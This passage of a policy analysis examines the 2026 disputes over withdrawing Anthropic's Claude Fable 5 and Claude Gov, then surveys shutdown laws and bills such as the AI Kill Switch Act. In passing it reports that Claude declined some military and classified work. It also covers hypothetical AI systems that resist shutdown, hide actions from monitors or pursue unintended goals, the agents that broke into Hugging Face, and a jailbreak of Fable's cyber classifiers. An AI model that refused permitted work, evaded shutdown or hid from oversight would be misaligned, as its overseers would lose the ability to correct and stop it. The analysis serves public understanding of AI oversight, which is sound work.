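times as likely from the cautious company as from the reluctant one, assuming that each decision was independent. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could collect such a log if the companies let them publish it. They would also need to record the planned release dates, so that others could work out what each pause cost, and any request to restart that a reviewer refused. The most informative case would be a company that kept a long pause in place after a competitor had released a better model.

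## Two disputes over who could switch off Claude

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused their own work in 2026, each chose what to halt. On 12 June, however, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, although the company thought the government's reasons were inadequate. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon feared that Anthropic could switch off or alter the Claude models that American forces were using, and excluded the company from its supply chain. An outside party's power to stop a system is most useful when the operator will not act, but it also gives users a reason to look for systems that nobody else can stop.

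### The order of 12 June

Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Anthropic released both on 9 June, Mythos to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence and Fable to the public. Fable came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that might help with a cyberattack. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, found prompts that got past the classifiers.

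Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, based on accounts from officials and a source close to Anthropic. All times are Eastern.

1. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon reported its findings to the administration. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.
2. Early on 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, without success.
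3. At 1 pm, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat". The source close to Anthropic said that it gave no further details.
4. The deadline passed at 2.30 pm with Fable still running.
5. At 5.21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls.
6. By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable.

The 90-minute deadline was therefore set in a telephone demand, hours before the legal order. Anthropic let that deadline pass, then complied with the order in a little over four and a half hours. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), whose script sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, logged the cut-off at 9.59 pm.

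In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence "until further notice" before any foreign national could use either model. He gave no reason, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that the company also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

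Anthropic's older models kept working, and Willison received an error message with instructions to use one of them, Opus 4.8. This reduced the loss for many users, but developers who had built their work around Fable had no warning. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the blackout unprecedented and "deeply jarring" for those developers. Nobody has published an estimate of the losses.

### How strong was the evidence?

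Anthropic set out its objections the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had offered only verbal evidence of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. This had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. No tester had found a *universal* jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that a general standard of withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading companies.

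Later tests supported Anthropic on the main point. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic conceded that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But every other model it tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

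These judgments come from Anthropic and an expert it consulted, and the government has not published a technical case that outsiders could compare with them. The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for the order. Nolan (2026) reports that officials worried about unauthorised Chinese access to the model. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

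A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix or pause Fable. This criticism is fair if a short pause would have given both sides time to examine the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, says in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked, even though he didn't think the supposed jailbreak was one.

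Anthropic was able and authorized to stop, and it knew at least roughly what worried the officials. But its refusal doesn't clearly show that it was unwilling to stop when it saw a danger, because it disputed that there was one. An outside authority can overrule an operator that is fooling itself about a danger, but it can also overrule an operator that has judged the danger correctly.

An agency with the authority to order a suspension may do so too readily because it bears only part of the resulting loss, whereas the operator in the decision model continues too readily because it bears only part of the harm. If a suspension would cause society a loss of 50 and prevent a harm of 100, it is worthwhile when the chance of the harm is above 50%. An agency that would be blamed for the whole harm but bears only a tenth of the loss would order the suspension at any chance above 5%.

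### Why Anthropic obeyed

The threat of prosecution was the most direct reason. Keeping Fable online had meant defying a request, but once the letter arrived it meant risking criminal penalties. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) notes that the company facing this risk had filed plans to sell its shares to the public. Anthropic also depended on the government's goodwill for future releases. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that "Companies will not screw with the White House" and that the order created a licensing system in practice.

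The order was legally doubtful. Commerce had often sent such letters to tell a single company that it needed a licence, mostly to export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country.

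It is also unclear whether letting a foreigner use Fable exports anything. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as outside the controls. Commerce might reply that a foreign laboratory could collect enough answers to train a copy. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses this argument but considers it weak, because under the rules a technology is not released just because someone could potentially gain access to it.

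A good legal argument was of little use to Anthropic while its models were offline. Mowshowitz thought the company could not challenge the order, though it might win if it did. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, though in practice the models returned through negotiation.

A government can get a company to delay a model without a legal order. Perez reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. OpenAI objected but complied, though its arrangements with the government were voluntary.

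### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after more than 18 days.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

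Nobody had decided in advance what would allow a restart. Lutnick's letter applied until further notice, so Anthropic had to find out through negotiation what would satisfy the government. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, it is hard to tell how much the new classifier removed a danger and how much it gave both sides a way to end the dispute.

### Could Anthropic disable Claude during a war?

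The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic had begun months earlier. Judge Rita Lin sets out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, since March 2025. The terms of use banned using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

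On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would "never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk.

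The government did argue that Anthropic might interfere in the middle of a war. In a March court filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, it wrote that the company "could attempt to disable its technology or preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during operations if the company felt the military was crossing its "red lines".

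Anthropic replied in April that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed, could not see how the Pentagon used them and had no technical means of controlling them, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). It added that the Pentagon could test each model before deploying it. Lin's order of 27 August largely settles the question of Anthropic's access. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a "backdoor", and Lin wrote that the company "undisputedly lacks any such access". Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene.

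Anthropic could still affect military operations by delivering a new version trained to refuse more tasks, or by no longer supplying new versions. A model already in use might also refuse an order because of its training. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan, pro-Pentagon commentary in PJ Media, reports that the appeal record describes Claude declining some work on threat assessments and classified documents. Lin found that, outside the negotiations over the terms, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. She traced one known set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model.

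A trained refusal works like an automatic stop. Anthropic sets the condition months earlier, and an officer who needs an answer may be unable to overrule it. Anthropic could not overrule it either once the model was inside a classified network. By contrast, Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two bans in the contract, so they would stop a forbidden use only if the military chose to comply.

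| | Fable 5 in June | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Who feared what | The government feared misuse by foreigners | The Pentagon feared interference by Anthropic |
| Could Anthropic cut off access? | Yes, and it did within hours | No, once the military had deployed the model |
| Could Anthropic change the model's behaviour? | Yes, for example by adding a classifier | Only in versions it had not yet delivered |
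| Could Anthropic see how people used it? | Yes, it kept customers' data for 30 days | No |
| What the government did | Required an export licence | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |

### Two courts, two laws

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the law Hegseth had used, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. The government's own behaviour counted against it, because Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before he called Anthropic a danger, and the department kept negotiating with the company immediately afterwards.

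The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. considered a second designation, made under a broader law that covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a system's operation. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against interference with the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one.

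Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", and that the department could reasonably fear the company would change the model's design to block military work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The fear that Anthropic would alter a future version was enough, so he did not need to find that a remote switch existed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

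The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the appeals court's decision does not ban Claude across the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

### Looking for systems that nobody else can stop

The Pentagon's conduct is the clearest evidence that users avoid systems with an outside veto. In January 2026, before the final break with Anthropic, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The department later began removing Claude and barred contractors from using it on department work. But it was hard for the department to end its reliance on Anthropic quickly. When it banned Claude, it also required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up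 to six months, and by August the government was discussing using Mythos in several sensitive areas.

Foreign users have a different worry, because in June the American government made Anthropic cut them off. An article for British businesses on Mondaq, a site that publishes legal advice, describes reliance on foreign technology as increasingly risky, especially for AI. It recommends older models, which a government is less likely to withdraw, and tested plans for switching to another supplier. Running a model in a British data centre would not remove the risk, since the supplier may still be able to connect and shut it down. Contracts also give customers little protection. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits, without paying for the resulting losses.

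This advice shows what lawyers expect, but not how many customers have moved. The International Criminal Court went further in 2025, before the order against Fable. It decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package after the United States imposed sanctions on the court and the press reported that its chief prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft denied that it had suspended services to the court. For AI, the nearest equivalent is an open-weight model, which users can download and run on their own machines. Once they have a copy, neither the developer nor its government can withdraw it.

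A customer deciding whether to keep using Claude has to weigh both the chance of a cut-off and the damage it would do. Suppose Claude is worth 100 a year to a foreign company, and a model the company can run itself is worth 90. If a cut-off would cost the company 60, switching makes sense once the yearly chance of one rises above 10 / 60, or about 17%. If a tested fallback reduces the damage to 20, the threshold rises to 50%. A government that wants to keep an effective way to shut Claude off therefore has an interest in making a cut-off less damaging, by giving warning where possible and leaving an older model running.

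Users who most expect to have their access to Claude cut off have the most reason to leave. They may include hospitals that fear a political dispute, but also hackers who fear detection. If both groups move to models that nobody can withdraw, the power to cut off access from outside will mostly apply to users who were unlikely to need stopping.

### Who should hold the stop?

The best argument for giving a military supplier some power to refuse is that the military may be under strategic pressure to continue. Anthropic also knows things about Claude that a commander may not. Dario Amodei told the department that the company based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, not on doubts about how the military runs its operations. Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare.

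The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* opposes a supplier's veto, arguing that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. The institute, which supported the government in the appeal, adds that a supplier's ability to withhold technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. This is a strong objection to a shutdown during a battle, when soldiers may depend on the system. It is stronger because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so even with a kill switch, the company would have had no reliable way to know when to use it.

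The objection is much weaker when a supplier refuses a purpose in advance. The military then has time to buy something else, and Amodei had offered in February to help it move to another provider without disrupting operations. He accepted that the department could choose its own supplier. Lin did too, but did not accept that it could punish Anthropic for disagreeing. But an advance refusal has little effect if a competitor accepts the same work, and Hegseth had already told Anthropic that there were others to choose from.

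There is more agreement that a government should be able to intervene when dangerous models are on the open market. Anthropic accepted this on the day it lost Fable, provided that the power came with a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". Mowshowitz would defer somewhat to the White House in an emergency if it had a good reason. The main objection to the June order is that its targets could not see the evidence or tell what would end it. Proposals for a statutory shutdown power try to address this. But clear rules would reassure American companies more than foreign customers, because a foreign hospital could still lose its model under a fair American law.

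## Shutdown powers in law and in pending bills

The US government used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 because it had no law written for stopping an AI system. Legislators have since proposed several. A law can require companies to build a way to stop their AI systems, but a company could fully comply and still leave a dangerous system running. A law can make a stop more likely by requiring operators to act, or by letting someone else order them to.

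### What existing laws require

Perez surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. Seven contain a binding requirement on stopping an AI system: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. None of the seven fully settles how the parties should coordinate a stop, what records they must preserve and when the system may run again. Britain, Canada, India and Australia had no binding AI statute in July 2026.

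The proportion depends on how one counts. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, all addressing the same problem. If we count them as one, seven of 28 instruments, or a quarter, have a binding requirement. More importantly, only three of the seven apply to a system while it is running. The others apply to a service or its use. For example, California's AI Transparency Act covers customers who alter a licensed system so that it can no longer include the required disclosures in its output. The provider must revoke such a customer's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

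Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to suspend its use if it has reason to think that even correct use may present a risk. Article 26 should make suspensions more likely, but the deployer loses money by stopping, and it judges the risk itself, relying on the provider's instructions.

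European authorities can require a provider to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and a recall can include disabling it, but they cannot use the stop button themselves. The Act sets out who must notify whom but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, the EU decided in July 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

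South Korea gives more power to officials. Article 60 of its 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the article only lets the science minister *recommend* that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a control that does not exist. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government would work in a real emergency. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop breaching its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

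Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities more completely than any other in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can require a suspension when necessary.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems whose developers used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

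Under the revenue test, a laboratory that released its first model in January and earned $2 billion from it by December would not be covered until the next year. A laboratory that used its models only for its own research would never be covered, however capable they became. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year, so the department could close such gaps.

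Companies under the law would have to keep the ability to do four things:

1. stop the model from producing outputs
2. end users' access to it
3. suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
4. shut the system down.

The department would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, switching off one capability or moving dependent work to an earlier version. The bill's term for this graduated approach is "deployment corrections", which O'Brien and colleagues used for the same idea.

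The government could order a company to act only after a "covered incident", which the bill defines as any of the following:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

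Only one of these requires anyone to suffer harm, so the government could step in early. The definition of lost control is so broad that, read literally, it might include an office assistant that cancels meetings nobody asked it to cancel.

A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the department would then verify.

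The bill would make stops possible and let someone outside the company order one, but it would not require the company to stop anything without an order. If a company found its agents hiding their actions from monitoring, it could report this on the fifteenth day and leave them running until the department ordered a stop.

Under the bill, fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a system that earns more than $7.3 billion a year, the larger fine would be less than the average daily revenue lost in a shutdown. The company would save running costs by shutting down, and defying the order would still be risky because the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce it. But the fine alone might not persuade the largest companies, and the bill has no criminal penalties, which the Commerce Department threatened in its June letter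 to Anthropic.

### Would it have covered the attack on Hugging Face?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. They claim that the bill addresses the problems behind both that attack and the June order against Anthropic (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) casts doubt on the first claim because a covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside an OpenAI test. The article adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, but OpenAI had not released the model involved.

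The bill's wording is open to argument on both points. It defines red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, as testing "in a controlled environment". A lawyer for the government could argue that agents inside another company's computers were no longer in one. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", a term the bill does not define. As for the unreleased model, the requirement to offer a system to third parties is in the definition of a covered company, while the definition of a covered system mentions only the value of the computing power. A company that already qualified because of one product might therefore have to keep a way to stop its expensive unreleased models too.

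The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Testers deliberately provoke models into deception and sabotage, and if the department received a report each time, its staff would soon become less attentive to reports. Congress could keep most of that benefit by excluding a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

Even a better definition might not have stopped the attack. If OpenAI had recognised an incident at the alert on 27 June, its report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. But the 15-day reporting period might not have started until 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

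The claim about Fable is also doubtful, because no one had accused the model of resisting shutdown, hiding from its overseers or causing damage. To order a shutdown under the bill, the government would probably have had to argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend.

By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unpassed bills lapse. His prospects may improve in the next Congress. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, and their party won majorities in both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

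### Other proposals in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which blocked the request without a vote on the bill's merits, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead.

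Kennedy's bill would let companies decide whether to use the switch. It would help if a company wanted to stop a system and otherwise could not, but not if the company preferred to keep the system running.

The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would let the government act before an incident. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power could cover a model still in training, which may be dangerous before it has any customers. As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its sponsors issued a summary of a version that would instead keep state laws that protect the public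 better, but according to Broadband Breakfast she had not yet published matching bill text.

### California's second attempt

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to halt a model's training, the model itself and every derivative they controlled, and to state in advance the conditions for a shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026), he cited concerns about stifling innovation and pointed out that smaller models, which the bill exempted, could be dangerous too.

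On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed an executive order that revived the idea. The order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, but did not require any company to install a switch (CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes that state officials be able to order an immediate shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The power is therefore aimed at unwilling companies, although officials would still have to distinguish a company that ignores a danger from one that has good grounds to dispute it.

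UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises the procedure. To order a shutdown, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate and update its guidance.

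The report also recommends that large developers demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and that companies report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. If OpenAI had recognised an incident on 27 June, a 48-hour deadline would have required a report by 29 June, almost two weeks before the break-in. A deadline helps only if staff recognise the incident, so the recommendations on independent auditors may matter as much as the shutdown power. Auditors would test models throughout development and give regulators unredacted findings. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

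None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

| Instrument | Must a stop exist? | Can officials order one? | Must the operator stop without an order? | Status in December 2026 |
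|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, in high-risk systems | They can order withdrawal or recall | Yes, if a deployer has reason to see a risk | Enacted, high-risk duties postponed |
| Korea's Informatization Act | Recommended only | Yes, to prevent imminent harm to people | No | In force |
| Vietnam's AI law | Not specified | Yes, when necessary | Suspension is one option after a serious incident | In force |
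| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Yes, after a covered incident | No | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Yes | No | Left to the company | Fast procedure blocked |
| California's SB 1047 | Yes | No | The company sets its own conditions | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's recommendations | Yes, with a demonstration | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent | Companies must have containment protocols | Needs legislation |

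### Is there a single switch?

Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an AI agent. Different companies usually control them, so a law that gives one company a switch may not be enough.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Instructions it has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The agent's program, which may try another tool |
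| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud company | The program, if someone restarts it elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program, with requests already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Processors already sold |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Orders already placed with other systems |

The AI Kill Switch Act covers the model and users' access to it, but not the cloud servers, processors or electricity. According to Perez, no law in force covers these either. He wants every company that controls one of the six places to maintain a way to stop the system there. He also wants all the companies needed for a shutdown to agree on a binding plan before an agent goes into use. In an emergency, he thinks the responsible agency should be able to give orders to cloud companies and model-hosting services as well as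 to the developer.

The Conficker computer worm shows why Perez does not want to rely on goodwill. It began spreading in 2008, and containing it took antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that register web addresses, all working together voluntarily. One participant said later that the group could not force anyone to do anything, "because they'd quit". Even a binding plan cannot recall a payment or message that an agent has already sent, so shutdown laws will work better against continuing harm than against harm that takes a few seconds.

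### What a shutdown would break

Hospitals, banks and power companies may depend on a model that the government orders offline. The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply to a small company selling prescription software, but the software would stop working if it relied on a model that the department had shut down.

The bill deals with this only in part. The department must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and an emergency order must be proportionate to the incident. But the bill does not explicitly require the Secretary to weigh the harm the shutdown itself would cause. California's proposal that officials use the least restrictive measure would be a stronger safeguard. Perez would also require orders to specify the activity to stop and to limit disruption to other users, and he wants fallback systems that do not depend on AI.

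A restart condition would also reduce the harm. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act would have no expiry date, and the bill does not specify what a company must show to get one lifted. In June, Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what it needed to show. Perez proposes that each order expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary, and that it state the conditions for restarting and who can certify that the company has met them.

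### Who might misuse the switch

An attacker who could imitate an official order could shut down a service that millions of people use. Frankel faced the same problem with destruct codes for missiles. To prevent this, Perez says the system must verify both who sent a command and whether that person has the right to give it. The equipment that checks and carries out the command should be independent of the AI agent, so that the agent cannot disable it or decide that the command does not apply.

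A cryptographic check does not protect against a genuine official with a bad motive. This risk is not just theoretical, since Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not reply within five days. The order would stay in force throughout, though the company could also challenge it in a federal appeals court. These rules suit a real emergency, in which a delay could be disastrous, but an unjustified order could do damage for a week before the Secretary's deadline to reply.

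American courts might also limit such a law. *Would it even be constitutional to pause AI*, published by the Washington think tank AEI, cites a precedent that treats computer code as speech protected by the First Amendment. It adds that the Defense Production Act does not clearly let the president stop an AI system developed in the United States. An order to halt a system that is causing damage would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing code, so the precedent threatens a broad pause more than a narrow emergency power.

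### When the government does not want to stop

Officials may be as reluctant as companies to shut down a system if they fear a foreign rival will take the lead. The Secretary of Homeland Security answers to President Trump, who opposes a slowdown. The accord he and six companies signed in September recommends audits but does not provide for halting a system. States can hesitate for similar reasons, as Newsom's 2024 veto shows. He worried about innovation in an industry based largely in California.

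Giving the power to more than one government would make its use more likely. If the federal government and California each had a 50% chance of ordering a warranted stop, and decided independently, the chance that at least one of them would order it would be 75%. But if each also had a 10% chance of ordering a needless stop, the chance of at least one needless stop would rise from 10% to 19%. The two governments might share the same fears about China, and then a second authority would make less difference.

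Researchers have also proposed processors that run only while they hold a licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew from time to time. If nobody renewed it, the system would stop. Every bill in Congress does the reverse, letting a system run until someone decides to stop it. A regulator under strategic pressure could still renew each licence without looking at the evidence, as some officers in Gaza did when approving targets.

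Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must report to Congress after ordering a company to act, but not after deciding not to act on a reported incident. The bill also exempts companies' nonpublic reports from freedom of information laws. The public might therefore never learn that the department had known about a dangerous system and let it run. Congress could require the Secretary to explain decisions not to act as well, at least in a confidential report to its committees.
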